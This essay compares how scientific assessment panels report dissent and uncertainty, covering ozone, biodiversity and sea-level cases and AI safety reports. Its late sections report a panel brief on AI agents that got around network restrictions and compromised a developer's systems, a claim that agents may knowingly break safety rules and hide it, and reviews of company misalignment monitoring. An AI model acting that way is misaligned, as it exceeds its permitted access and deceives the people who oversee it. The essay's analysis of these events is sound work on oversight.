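When British scientists reported in 1985 that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen steeply, the models of the time could not reproduce the loss. Researchers proposed three main explanations:

- **Chlorine.** Clouds in the extremely cold polar stratosphere were converting chlorine from CFCs into forms that destroy ozone quickly.
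- **Winds.** A change in circulation was lifting ozone-poor air from lower levels, so the ozone had moved and nothing had destroyed it.
- **The sun.** High solar activity around 1980 had produced extra nitrogen oxides, which also destroy ozone.

Each explanation implied something different about the air in the hole. If chlorine was responsible, the air should contain a lot of chlorine monoxide, the molecule that forms when a chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone. If winds were responsible, the air should be rising and rich in gases from near the ground. The solar explanation required high levels of nitrogen oxides.

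In August and September 1987, NASA and its partners flew two research aircraft into the region from Punta Arenas in southern Chile. One of them, the ER-2, can fly at about 18 kilometres and carried an instrument that the Harvard chemist James Anderson and colleagues had built to measure chlorine monoxide.

On 23 August the instrument found high levels of chlorine monoxide inside the polar vortex, the ring of winds that isolates the air over Antarctica in winter, but ozone there had not yet fallen much. By 16 September ozone had fallen much further, and the two measurements had become near mirror images. Ozone dropped sharply where the plane crossed into air with far more chlorine monoxide than usual, and even small rises in chlorine monoxide matched small falls in ozone.

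Comparing the September flight with August made the case for chlorine much stronger, because the chlorine monoxide was there before the ozone disappeared. The September flight alone might have shown only that the two gases change at the edge of the vortex. Other instruments found low nitrogen oxides, which counted against the solar explanation. They also measured gases that indicated the air was sinking, which counted against the idea that winds were lifting ozone-poor air. Meteorology still mattered, because the vortex kept the air cold and isolated enough for the chlorine chemistry to work.

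In 1985, the World Meteorological Organization and NASA organised the main international assessment before the flights. It noted the Antarctic decline as recent evidence that scientists were still analysing, and did not name a cause. The hole had added to public pressure for a treaty, but the negotiators in Montreal had no agreed explanation for it. They adopted the protocol on 16 September 1987, the same day as the decisive flight.

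In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a large group of scientists led by NASA, concluded that the weight of evidence strongly indicated that man-made chlorine was primarily responsible for the Antarctic ozone hole. The first assessment under the Montreal Protocol, in 1989, reached much the same conclusion but named bromine as well as chlorine.

The assessors handled both stages well. In 1985 they reported the ozone decline but did not guess at the cause. After the flights, they named the cause without waiting for every scientist to agree. They could do this because an aircraft could test the rival explanations' predictions within a few weeks.

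### TEAP's rule on minority views

TEAP can rarely settle its disputes by measurement. For example, no measurement can show whether an alternative to methyl bromide is "economically feasible". Under its terms of reference, the panel and its committees should therefore work by consensus, but their reports must reflect any minority views appropriately.

Suppose that when Australian strawberry nurseries asked for 29 tonnes of methyl bromide, one committee member had thought they could manage with 20. Under a strict consensus rule, that member would have had to give in or hold up the recommendation. TEAP's rule would have let the committee recommend the full amount and publish a minority statement explaining the member's lower figure. Delegates could then have questioned both sides at their mid-year meeting, and Australia would still have had an answer in time for the annual decision.

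The word "appropriately" in the rule leaves the majority to decide how much space a dissenter gets. The rule also doesn't require dissenters to give reasons, although a minority statement without them would be of little use to a delegate.

### The four terms IPBES uses

IPBES has a more systematic way to report uncertainty, which it calls confidence language. Authors rate each main finding on the quantity and quality of the evidence, and on how far the evidence and the experts agree. The two ratings together determine which of four terms describes the finding.

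| | High agreement | Low agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Much good evidence** | Well established | Unresolved |
| **Little or weak evidence** | Established but incomplete | Inconclusive |

The pollination assessment rated it "well established" that neonicotinoid insecticides can harm bees under controlled conditions. It rated the evidence of harm to wild bees in real fields "established but incomplete", because there were very few studies, and the evidence for managed honeybee colonies "unresolved", because study results conflicted. A minister can see from these terms that more field studies of wild bees would help, and that someone needs to work out why the honeybee results differ.

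The terms describe the state of the evidence, not how probable or serious something is. The IPCC has a separate scale for probability, on which "likely" means a chance of at least 66 per cent. Readers can misinterpret even terms with fixed definitions. David Budescu and colleagues (2009) gave volunteers sentences from IPCC reports and found that the volunteers took words such as "very likely" to mean probabilities much closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. Printing the numbers next to the words reduced the problem.

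IPBES has no confidence term for a dispute about values. If authors disagree about whether to count species or measure the health of ecosystems, they can't resolve this by choosing a box in the IPBES confidence table.

### How IPBES got to one million species

The most famous number in any IPBES report is the estimate in the 2019 global assessment that around one million animal and plant species are threatened with extinction. Andy Purvis, in *How did IPBES Estimate '1 Million Species At Risk of Extinction'*, explained the method. Purvis, who had worked on the estimate, set out the full calculation in the Natural History Museum's *A million threatened species?*

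| Group | Estimated species | Share threatened | Threatened species |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insects | 5.5 million | 10% | 550,000 |
| Other animals and plants | 2.6 million | 25% | 650,000 |
| Total | 8.1 million | | 1,200,000 |

The authors rounded the total to one million because the inputs were too imprecise for anything more exact.

The 25 per cent figure is the best supported of these inputs. Experts have assessed nearly 100,000 species of animals and plants against fixed criteria for the Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN). Across the groups with good coverage, about a quarter of species are threatened on average.

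The figure for insects is weaker because it relies on a few well-studied groups, such as dragonflies worldwide and bees and butterflies in Europe. Purvis gives estimates of 10 to 15 per cent for these groups, and the authors chose the lower end.

Nobody knows the total number of species, since scientists have named only about 1.7 million animals and plants. IPBES used a 2011 estimate by Camilo Mora and colleagues, which relies on patterns in how biologists classify life. In well-known groups, the number of families in an order helps to predict the number of genera, which in turn helps to predict the number of species. Mora and colleagues applied these patterns to groups in which many species are still undiscovered.

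Purvis's published explanation contains two small slips. It gives a quarter of 2.6 million as 625,000 instead of 650,000, and it describes insects as 75 per cent of the total, although 5.5 million is about 68 per cent of 8.1 million. Using 75 per cent throughout gives about 1.1 million threatened species, so neither slip changes the headline figure.

The other uncertainties affect the total much more. If 15 per cent of insects are threatened, the total number of threatened species rises to nearly 1.5 million. According to Purvis, most careful recent estimates of the number of species lie between 5 and 20 million. Scaling the estimate to that range gives a total between about 740,000 and almost 3 million. One million is a reasonable cautious estimate, but the true number could easily be twice as large.

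Critics attacked the weak inputs. *U.N. Says 1 Million Species Will Go Extinct*, in the American magazine Reason, argued that the insect estimate was where the numbers "really get boosted", and pointed out that IPBES itself had called its 10 per cent figure "tentative". A commentator in The Globe Post called the one million figure "neither right nor wrong" and hugely uncertain. Others objected that IUCN had listed fewer than 28,000 threatened species, or that counting undescribed species was unscientific.

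Purvis has good answers to the last two objections. IUCN has assessed only a small share of all species, so its list was never meant to be a total, and IUCN endorsed this use of its data. Leaving out undescribed species would mean treating their number as zero, which is certainly wrong. Undescribed species may even be in more danger than described ones, because they tend to live in smaller areas.

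Purvis also warns about critics with a financial interest in discrediting the assessment. Some critics may well have had one, but that doesn't refute the objection about uncertainty, which Purvis's own figures largely support.

IPBES could have avoided part of the trouble. It published the summary for policymakers before the full chapters, so journalists had the number but couldn't look up the calculation. It rated the total "established but incomplete" in the background section of the summary, but gave no rating in the headline message. It also dropped the range of half a million to a million that AFP had reported from the draft. A sentence with a range and a short explanation of the insect estimate would have left critics with fewer omissions to point out.

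The word "threatened" also caused confusion. It covers three Red List categories, and a species in the lowest-risk category, "vulnerable", has at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction within 100 years. Many threatened species could therefore survive the century even without further help, but readers would struggle to tell that from a headline about a million species going extinct.

The headlines had led critics to question the number's credibility and, on that basis, the credibility of the whole report and of IPBES. *Biodiversity and species extinction* (2020), written by two of the global assessment's authors, argues that a count of species is a limited measure of what is happening to nature, because biodiversity loss can harm people even when no species dies out. A fishing village, for example, suffers when its fish become scarce, even if the species survives elsewhere.

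### How consensus hid the risk from Antarctic ice

The biodiversity panel's estimate that about a million species are threatened with extinction gave governments a number to debate. When experts can't agree on a number, they sometimes leave it out, and readers may then assume the risk is zero.

*Discerning Experts* (2019), by Michael Oppenheimer, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues, examines how scientists assessed acid rain, ozone depletion and the West Antarctic ice sheet. They argue that assessors feel pressure to speak with one voice because they expect disagreement to weaken their authority. This favours conclusions that the most cautious members can accept. A possibility that half the group takes seriously may not appear in the main findings, even though governments would want to know about it.

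The West Antarctic ice sheet holds enough ice to raise sea level by several metres. Much of it rests on ground below sea level, so warm ocean water could destabilise it. In its 2001 report, the IPCC judged a large loss of this ice in the twenty-first century very unlikely. In 2002, however, the Larsen B ice shelf on the Antarctic Peninsula broke up within weeks, and the glaciers behind it sped up. The models scientists used for projections could not reproduce such behaviour.

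By 2007, IPCC scientists no longer trusted the old models of ice flow and had not agreed on a replacement. The IPCC's 2007 report projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, leaving out any future rapid changes in ice flow. Its summary for policymakers disclosed the omission and stated that no upper bound could be given, but the table still showed 59 centimetres as the top of the range. A coastal planner who treated that figure as the worst case would have been badly misled, and might even have thought the outlook had improved, because the top of the range in the 2001 report was 88 centimetres.

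The IPCC handled the question better in 2021. It projected a likely sea-level rise of up to about one metre by 2100 under very high emissions. It also said that a rise approaching two metres could not be ruled out, and marked that statement as low confidence. Scientists still disagreed about the ice sheets, but a planner designing a flood barrier for London or Shanghai could now see how much difference the disagreement made, in metres.

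This is a strong argument for reporting the range of serious expert views, especially when the harm could be very large. But consensus can also hide a minority of experts who think the danger is exaggerated, so the argument doesn't show that consensus always understates danger. A government deciding whether to spend billions on a sea wall would want to know about those experts too.

### The case against publishing dissent

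A serious objection to publishing dissent is that people with an interest in delay will exploit it. Much of the evidence comes from *Merchants of Doubt* (Oreskes and Conway, 2010), which describes how tobacco and fossil-fuel interests promoted a small number of dissenting scientists to make settled questions look open. An official minority statement would have been very useful to those interests.

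In a survey experiment in the United States, Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen (2014) found that even a modest amount of scientific disagreement reduced public support for environmental policy. But Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found in several experiments that giving a numerical range instead of a single figure reduced trust only slightly. Publishing ranges therefore seems to do little harm, though open dissent may do more.

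Even so, hiding disagreement among experts protects an assessment less than one might expect. Critics of the million-species estimate could attack the insect figure without a dissenting author to cite. Hidden disagreements can also leak, and readers may then wonder what else the experts have withheld.

TEAP's approach limits the danger because only appointed experts can add a minority view to its reports, so a lobby group can't insert one from outside. An assessment could go further by requiring dissenters to cite their evidence and printing the majority's reply beside the dissent. A member who merely dislikes a conclusion would then have little to publish. On an AI panel, dissent by an American or Chinese member would still attract attention because of the member's nationality, so written reasons would be especially important.

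### How the AI Safety Report treats disagreement

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the founders' rule that authors should state where experts agree and explain where and why they don't. The chair and secretariat first try to reach consensus among the advisers nominated by governments. If that fails, the chair decides, and advisers who still disagree may have their views noted in footnotes or an appendix, as happened with Ireland's complaint about the tone of the interim version.

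The rule lets a government put an objection on record without holding up the report. It is less useful to readers who want to understand the science, because Ireland used its note to comment on the overall tone and did not identify a finding it thought was wrong. The rule also covered only the first report's interim and full versions. Bengio and colleagues describe a review process for the 2026 edition in which the writers incorporate feedback "where appropriate", and mention no right to a footnote.

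The report does describe disagreements in the wider field. The 2025 edition set out three positions on whether humans could lose control of AI, according to e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*. Some experts considered it implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw it as a modest risk that deserved attention because of its severity. Listing the three positions is much better than averaging them, but a minister would also need to know why the experts disagree. They might expect different technical progress, for example, or disagree about whether developers could notice and correct a problem in time.

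The 2026 edition is more informative about jobs. Bengio and colleagues report that some economists expect new jobs to offset the losses, while others think widespread automation could significantly reduce employment and wages. The early evidence they cite showed no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations such as writing. Both camps can accept these results because they disagree mainly about what happens as the technology improves. The edition also uses four OECD scenarios for AI progress to 2030, from stagnation to acceleration. Showing readers these extremes avoids the mistake of the 2007 sea-level table.

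The report's disclaimer is harder to interpret. The report doesn't necessarily represent the views of its chair, any individual contributor or the governments that supported it, yet the chair has ultimate responsibility for it. Readers can't find out how many of the contributors would agree with a particular sentence.

### "Broad consensus" on the UN AI Panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a mandate to document both scientific consensus and disagreements. The panel reports "broad consensus" in the disclaimer to its *Preliminary Report* and also records its members' "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings.

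"Unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous". The panel probably inherited the wording, because almost the same sentence appears in *Governing AI for Humanity*, the report of the temporary UN AI Advisory Body, which proposed the panel. That group called its text a "majority consensus", which at least suggests that more than half agreed, while "broad" could mean 39 of the panel's 40 members or 25.

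A disclaimer like this is a practical way to get 40 people to sign a report within a few months, but it applies equally to every sentence. Readers can't tell whether the members agreed unanimously that AI performs badly in most languages and argued for days about catastrophic risk, or the other way round. This is more troubling because Maria Ressa described the report as the floor of the panel's concern. If some members are more worried than the text suggests, governments ought to know what worries them, for the same reason that a coastal planner ought to know about two metres of sea-level rise.

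Tucker and colleagues argued in July 2026 that the panel had presented a "smoothed" consensus although its mandate requires it to document disagreement. Disagreement is to be expected among 40 experts from different disciplines and regions. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish a threshold for consensus and explain how it treats minority positions. Where experts disagree, they say, the panel should present the competing views and the basis for each, in calibrated language that shows the strength of the evidence.

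The criticism is a little too broad. The panel devotes a section to subjects on which it can't draw confident conclusions, including productivity, jobs, biological misuse and whether governance measures work. It often gives the reason, such as the economists' different assumptions. But these are gaps in the research, and the section doesn't cover where the panel's own members disagreed about how to interpret what is known.

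The request for calibrated language is well founded, because the panel uses "may" for two different kinds of claim in its executive summary. It writes that AI-assisted screening of scientific literature "may have reduced workloads by roughly 60%" in some settings, an effect that researchers have tried to measure. On the same page, it writes that the gap between AI's capabilities and the management of its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", a future event for which nobody has comparable data. If the panel had used IPBES's terms, readers could have seen the difference at once.

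Tucker and colleagues also object that the panel doesn't explain why it gave more prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the inequalities existing systems cause. This is partly a disagreement about values, because confidence terms can't determine how much space a possible catastrophe deserves compared with a smaller harm that is already happening. But the panel could publish the reasons for its priorities, so that readers who weigh the harms differently could adjust for them.

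### The dispute over the first thematic brief

The panel's first thematic brief led to a sharper dispute. It examined the Hugging Face break-in, in which the agents also got around network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems. The panel and its critics agree on these basic facts but disagree about what they are evidence of.

Besides the neglect of basic cybersecurity, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI sees a more serious problem in how developers now train agents. It thinks this training can give agents goals of their own, and that such agents may knowingly break safety rules and hide what they have done.

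In October 2026 Tucker and colleagues replied that the technology had not failed. In their account, OpenAI gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced its rules weakly, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They ask why the panel chose this case for its first brief and treated it as a problem specific to AI agents rather than a familiar failure of secure design and oversight. They also want much more emphasis on making companies legally liable. The panel discussed liability but noted difficulties such as proving causation and defining reasonable care.

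The brief's language also drew criticism. The panel explains that words such as "goal" and "try" are shorthand for observable behaviour and don't imply humanlike minds, but it also writes that agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" to benefit their group. Tucker and colleagues are right that "willingly" goes beyond shorthand. They add that the text an agent produces while working reflects what is plausible given its training data and context, so investigators should be careful about reading motives into it.

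The researchers' argument is weaker when they treat it as well known that such systems categorically have no intentions. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about this, and three months earlier the researchers had asked the panel not to present contested questions as settled. The break-in is also documented, whatever the agents' written reasoning meant, so the caution applies more to claims about motives and deliberate concealment.

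Tucker and colleagues also criticise how the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI handled extreme outcomes. The panel reported that some experts consider human marginalisation or extinction plausible, that others dismiss it as highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate of the likelihood exists. They see this as a supposedly neutral position that still justifies concern about a contested story. But leaving the possibility out would have repeated the IPCC's mistake with Antarctic ice. The panel also declined to treat uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable, which is a sensible way to report a risk nobody can yet quantify. Its report would have been even more useful if it had explained which assumptions separate the two groups of experts.

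Parts of this dispute are about values, including how much blame a company deserves and whether governments should rely on liability or on technical standards. The part about causes is more like the argument over the ozone hole, because the two accounts make different predictions. If poor security and a badly designed task explain the agents' behaviour, that behaviour should largely stop when agents have a legitimate way to finish the task and face clear, enforced rules. If training has given them goals that conflict with their instructions, some agents should keep looking for loopholes even then.

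Both explanations could be partly right, as with the ozone hole, where chlorine needed the cold, isolated air of the vortex to destroy so much ozone. The panel may not run such an experiment itself, but its next brief could describe one and explain what each result would mean.

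## Independent measurement and company-held data

An assessment panel that runs no experiments depends on evidence that others collect and agree to share. If a company holds the only data on a question, the panel can use what the company publishes or leave the question open, but it can't find out what the company left out. Ozone scientists have an unusual advantage because governments report how much of each controlled chemical their factories make, and scientists can compare those reports with measurements of the air. They did this with CFC-11, a chemical used to make foam, whose emissions rose after the 2010 ban.

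### How scientists infer emissions from the air

CFC-11 suits this kind of check very well. Scientists have found none of it in air trapped in polar snow before factories began making it, which indicates that it has no significant natural source. Sunlight destroys almost all of it in the stratosphere, but so slowly that it stays in the air for about 52 years on average. That gives winds time to spread it around the world, so a small number of stations can track the global total.

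Two networks do most of the measuring, according to *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021), which SAP prepared for the parties. The US agency NOAA runs one, and an international group of researchers runs the other, called AGAGE. Some stations analyse the air on site many times a day, while at others staff fill flasks every week and send them to a laboratory. The two networks' CFC-11 readings agree to within about half a per cent.

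Scientists can then work out emissions with simple accounting:

emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount destroyed

In the decade after 2002, the air held roughly 5.7 million tonnes of CFC-11. The gas has an average lifetime of 57.5 years, so sunlight would have destroyed about 100,000 tonnes a year. But the amount in the air fell by only about 50,000 tonnes a year, so emissions must have replaced the other 50,000 or so. Much of this was expected, because old foam and refrigerators still leak CFC-11 made before the ban. Scientists call this leftover stock the "bank".

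Estimates of the lifetime run from 43 to 67 years, which makes the level of emissions uncertain by around 10,000 tonnes a year. This uncertainty matters much less when measuring how emissions change over a few years, because an error in the lifetime affects the earlier and later figures almost equally.

### The slowdown after 2012

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (May 2018) that the fall in CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated average emissions of 67,000 tonnes a year for 2014 to 2016, 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes more than the average for 2002 to 2012. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006.

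CFC-11 levels could also fall more slowly without higher emissions if winds carried less of the gas up to the stratosphere, where sunlight destroys it. Montzka and colleagues tested this by comparing the hemispheres. Most emissions come from the north, and air takes about a year to mix between north and south, so the north always has slightly more CFC-11. This difference grew by about 50 per cent after 2012. It didn't grow in computer simulations with constant emissions, so changing winds alone could not explain the readings. However, the simulations also suggested that winds had contributed to the slowdown, and that emissions might have risen by as little as half of the 13,000 tonnes.

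Measurements at Mauna Loa in Hawaii suggested that the source was in eastern Asia. Every autumn, winds bring polluted air there from that region. Since 2009, two industrial chemicals that the region emits in large amounts had risen and fallen together in the autumn samples. CFC-11 began to rise and fall with them only after 2012.

That left the question of whether the CFC-11 was old or new. Demolishing old buildings releases some CFC-11 from foam, but this should have happened first in developed countries, and American emissions had fallen between 2008 and 2014. For old CFC-11 to explain the figures, the share of the stored gas that leaks each year would have had to double in 15 years. Factories can also make CFC-11 by accident while producing other chemicals, but probably not much. Montzka and colleagues concluded that the most likely explanation was unreported new production.

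This is an argument by elimination, so it mattered that other scientists could check it. SAP's 2018 assessment added readings from AGAGE, a separate network. They confirmed the finding but slightly lowered the estimated rise, to about 10,000 tonnes a year, or 15 per cent.

### Tracing part of the rise to eastern China

Remote stations can measure the global total, but finding a source takes stations downwind of it. Two such stations were near eastern China, one at Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, and one on Hateruma, an island in southern Japan. Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019) used both in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*.

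When polluted air reaches a station, the CFC-11 reading rises above the background level. Rigby and colleagues used weather models to work out where the air had been over the previous days, then found the map of emissions that best reproduced the readings. They found that eastern China emitted 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This was at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise in emissions.

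Chipperfield and colleagues later put eastern China's share of the rise at 60 ± 40 per cent, or anywhere from a fifth to all of it. The direction of the change was much more certain than its size.

Air measurements can trace emissions to a province but not to a factory. Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, asked Chinese foam companies what they used, and more than 85 per cent of those surveyed confirmed using CFC-11. Companies willing to talk to investigators may not be typical, but their answers fitted the readings at Gosan, which came from a different method.

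### The parties' requests and China's response

The parties had already made their requests to SAP and TEAP at the Quito meeting in November 2018, before Rigby and colleagues published. In the same decision (Ozone Secretariat, *Decision XXX/3*), they gave governments with relevant data until 1 March 2019 to submit it and asked every government to report any breach that might have contributed to the rise.

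A year later, the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXI/3* added more practical questions. The parties asked TEAP to look at where the world's CFC-11 banks are, how to detect products that contain the chemical, and why anyone would make it illegally, including whether substitutes were available and affordable. They asked SAP to identify gaps in monitoring and suggest ways to pass on early signs of unexpected emissions.

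TEAP concluded that most of the new CFC-11 had probably gone into insulating foam. Because foam holds most of its gas for years, factories must have made considerably more CFC-11 than had so far escaped.

The Chinese government inspected factories in late 2018 and 2019. According to UNEP, China also tightened its regulations and enforcement and introduced laboratory methods for finding CFC-11 in products. But the inspectors found much less illegal production than the air measurements implied. EIA points out that the official enforcement data didn't match EIA's findings or explain the scale of the emissions.

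Even if the inspectors missed something, global CFC-11 emissions fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes (26 ± 9 per cent) between 2018 and 2019, returning to about their level before the rise. Emissions from eastern China fell by 10,000 ± 3,000 tonnes between 2014–2017 and 2019, which accounted for 60 ± 30 per cent of the global decline over that period. In autumn 2019, CFC-11 levels at Mauna Loa no longer rose and fell with those of other pollutants from Asia.

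Enforcement probably helped reduce CFC-11 emissions, but it may not explain the whole decline. Factories make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride and often produce another banned chemical, CFC-12, alongside it. In eastern China, emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 fell a year or two before emissions of CFC-11 did. CFC-11 production may therefore have started to decline before Montzka and colleagues published their findings.

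Chipperfield and colleagues put the total unexpected emissions from 2012 to 2019 at between 120,000 and 440,000 tonnes. They expect these emissions to delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole by between six months and three years. The emissions range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much the old bank would have leaked anyway.

### Regions without monitoring stations

Scientists never located the source of the rest of the rise, because the stations covered too little of the world. Chipperfield and colleagues list 20 ground stations in the global networks. None is on the African mainland, in South America or in South Asia. A factory in one of those regions could raise the global total without anyone being able to locate it. Some existing data were also hard to get. In 2021, public data centres did not hold the readings from Shangdianzi in China or from two Japanese stations, including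 Hateruma.

The parties now have a similar problem with HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product when factories make the refrigerant HCFC-22. The Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion* (2025) gives two estimates of emissions in 2023. The Scientific Assessment Panel inferred 14,200 ± 700 tonnes from atmospheric measurements, while the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel estimated 1,600 to 3,700 tonnes from reported data and knowledge of the industrial processes. The *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel* (2025) puts the gap between the emissions inferred from the atmosphere and those that countries reported at 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes.

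Neither panel can explain the difference. Factories may be destroying less of the gas than they report, or there may be an unknown source. The regional estimates together account for only 43 ± 10 per cent of global emissions. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) lists the discrepancies in HFC emissions among the more contentious subjects at that year's meeting of the parties. This isn't surprising, because everybody knows that some reports are wrong but not which ones.

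Still, the parties know about the problem only because their two panels used different evidence. A single panel relying on factory reports might have published the low figure with some confidence.

Closing the gaps in monitoring is slow, fairly mundane work. The EU paid for a trial on Bhola Island in Bangladesh, where the University of Dhaka helped collect air in flasks and the University of Bristol analysed it from February 2023 to June 2025. The organisers learned that a site needs a tower at least 30 metres high, reliable electricity, road access and a way to get flasks through customs. Experts now suggest starting with three stations in poorly covered regions. Each would have a six-month survey and two years of flask sampling before permanent monitoring began.

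Independent measurement needs money every year, including years when it finds no problems. The EU has offered another €4.5 million. In November 2025, the parties asked for the search for sites to continue, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/1*. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) shows that regional monitoring was still on the agenda. Meanwhile, the existing network is shrinking, and in September 2026 the World Meteorological Organization warned that the world was losing its ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

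### How CFC makers pooled their figures

Scientists also needed production data, and for a long time the companies held the best figures. No company wanted its competitors to know how much it made or sold, so from the 1970s the main Western manufacturers sent their figures in confidence to an accounting firm, which added them up and published only the totals. An industry programme, the Alternative Fluorocarbons Environmental Acceptability Study (AFEAS), later took over the survey.

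Atmospheric scientists needed to know how much CFC-11 the industry had made in total and roughly what customers used it for, but not which company had made it. The uses helped them estimate when the gas would reach the air, because foam leaks it slowly and spray cans release it quickly.

The survey covered only the companies that took part. Producers in the Soviet Union, China and India did not, and as production moved to developing countries, the survey covered a shrinking share of the world total. Auditing the participating companies' books could not show how much other producers made.

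TEAP also has to work with confidential data. Its chemicals committee receives some production figures from the Secretariat only as totals. For HFC-23, it also used data that the factories' governments had submitted when applying to the Multilateral Fund for money to control the gas, which gave them a good reason to provide it. TEAP's recusal rules deal with members who know company secrets, but readers still can't check the confidential figures. This makes SAP's separate estimates from atmospheric measurements especially valuable.

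### Gaps in biodiversity records

The atmosphere is well mixed, so a flask of air from Hawaii contains information about factories thousands of kilometres away. IPBES has no equivalent, because a count of beetles in Germany provides almost no information about beetles in Borneo. People have to survey each place separately, and they have surveyed some places much more thoroughly than others.

The IPBES pollination assessment found that wild pollinators had declined in north-west Europe and North America. There was too little data to make any general statement about Latin America, Africa, Asia and Oceania, where most of the world's farmers live.

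Records are also skewed towards animals that people like to watch. *Taxonomic bias in biodiversity data and societal preferences* (Julien Troudet and colleagues, 2017) examined 626 million records in the Global Biodiversity Information Facility, a database that combines museum collections with sightings by scientists and volunteers. More than half were of birds, which make up less than 1 per cent of named species. This is part of the reason the IPBES estimate of a million threatened species relied on such a weak figure for insects.

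Amateurs collected some of the best insect data. Members of an entomological society in Krefeld set traps in 63 German nature reserves over 27 years. Caspar Hallmann and colleagues (2017) used the catches to calculate that the mass of flying insects had fallen by more than 75 per cent. Most tropical countries have no comparable record.

In its 2019 global assessment, IPBES sensibly published a list of missing data, including population trends for insects, fungi and parasites and surveys of the seabed. Research funders can use such a list. A list for AI would have to separate data that nobody has collected from data that companies may hold but outsiders can't see. Nobody has counted most tropical insects, so the remedy is to pay people to count them. But an AI company may already know how often its own safety monitoring fails, even if outsiders don't.

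### AI findings that rest on company disclosures

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes the institutions that could independently assess AI capabilities and risks as "embryonic", and warns that most countries depend on systems they cannot inspect or audit. An outsider could check some of the Panel's own findings much more fully than others.

| Finding in the *Preliminary Report* | Who can produce the evidence | What an outsider can check |
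| --- | --- | --- |
| The United States has 75% of the computing power in the top 500 AI supercomputers | Researchers who use public records and company announcements | Most of it, through building permits, power supplies and satellite images |
| The length of certain software tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months | Evaluators with access to the models | The results for any model that is available to the public |
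| Over a billion people use conversational AI every week | Mainly the companies, from their user counts | A rough figure, through surveys and web traffic |
| Leading developers restrict models that exceed their internal risk thresholds | The companies | That a model is restricted, but not the tests behind the decision |

Tucker and colleagues see the panel as inconsistent because it warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet relies heavily on evidence from developers or organisations close to them, such as benchmark scores and the doubling time for software tasks. They note that the panel doesn't explain how it corrects for this.

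They are right that the panel should explain how it weighs such evidence, but a company's test of a model it has never released would be a better example than the doubling time, because nobody outside the company can repeat that test. METR, which developed the doubling-time measure, designs and runs its own tests, and other researchers can repeat them on released models. "Developer-adjacent" is still a fair description, since METR needs the companies' cooperation to test unreleased models.

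The AI Safety Report has the same difficulty with some of its most important findings. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They also draw on companies' own investigations for evidence that criminals and government-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks.

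Findings like these are probably true, since a company has little to gain from inventing criminal customers, although warning that a model is dangerous can also advertise how powerful it is. But the findings are hard for a government to interpret. If one company reports ten cases of misuse and another reports none, the second may have better safeguards, or it may not be looking for misuse.

### METR's two reviews of Anthropic

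In late 2026, METR published two reviews of the AI company Anthropic that show how much difference access can make.

METR's October paper, *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. METR thought the claim was probably correct, but mostly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

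METR read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report, and then thought that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the published evidence implied. The UN AI Panel, or anyone else with only the public version, would therefore have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring, even if every published sentence was accurate.

The November review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, examined how quickly the company's models were improving. Using internal data, METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to the help AI now gives Anthropic's researchers, and judged that the company's August risk report had understated this acceleration.

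Readers of the November review get these conclusions but little of the evidence for them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it thought publication could help other developers move faster. This may well be a sincere safety concern, but a company would also want to withhold such evidence for commercial reasons. Readers who can't see the evidence can't judge whether the redactions went too far.

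METR criticised Anthropic in public both times, so it clearly did not just repeat what the company wanted to hear. But its reviews are weaker evidence than the CFC-11 measurements. AGAGE could confirm NOAA's result with its own instruments, and anybody who doubted the calculation could redo it. Nobody can check METR's estimate in these ways without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic also agreed to the reviews, and companies with more to hide are less likely to agree, so it is risky to generalise from one company to the whole industry.

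A reviewer could reduce the damage from redaction by describing in general terms what kind of evidence each removed passage contained, which conclusion it supported, and whether it made the reviewer more or less worried. METR's remark about the withheld monitoring examples did roughly this and was one of the most useful parts of the October review.

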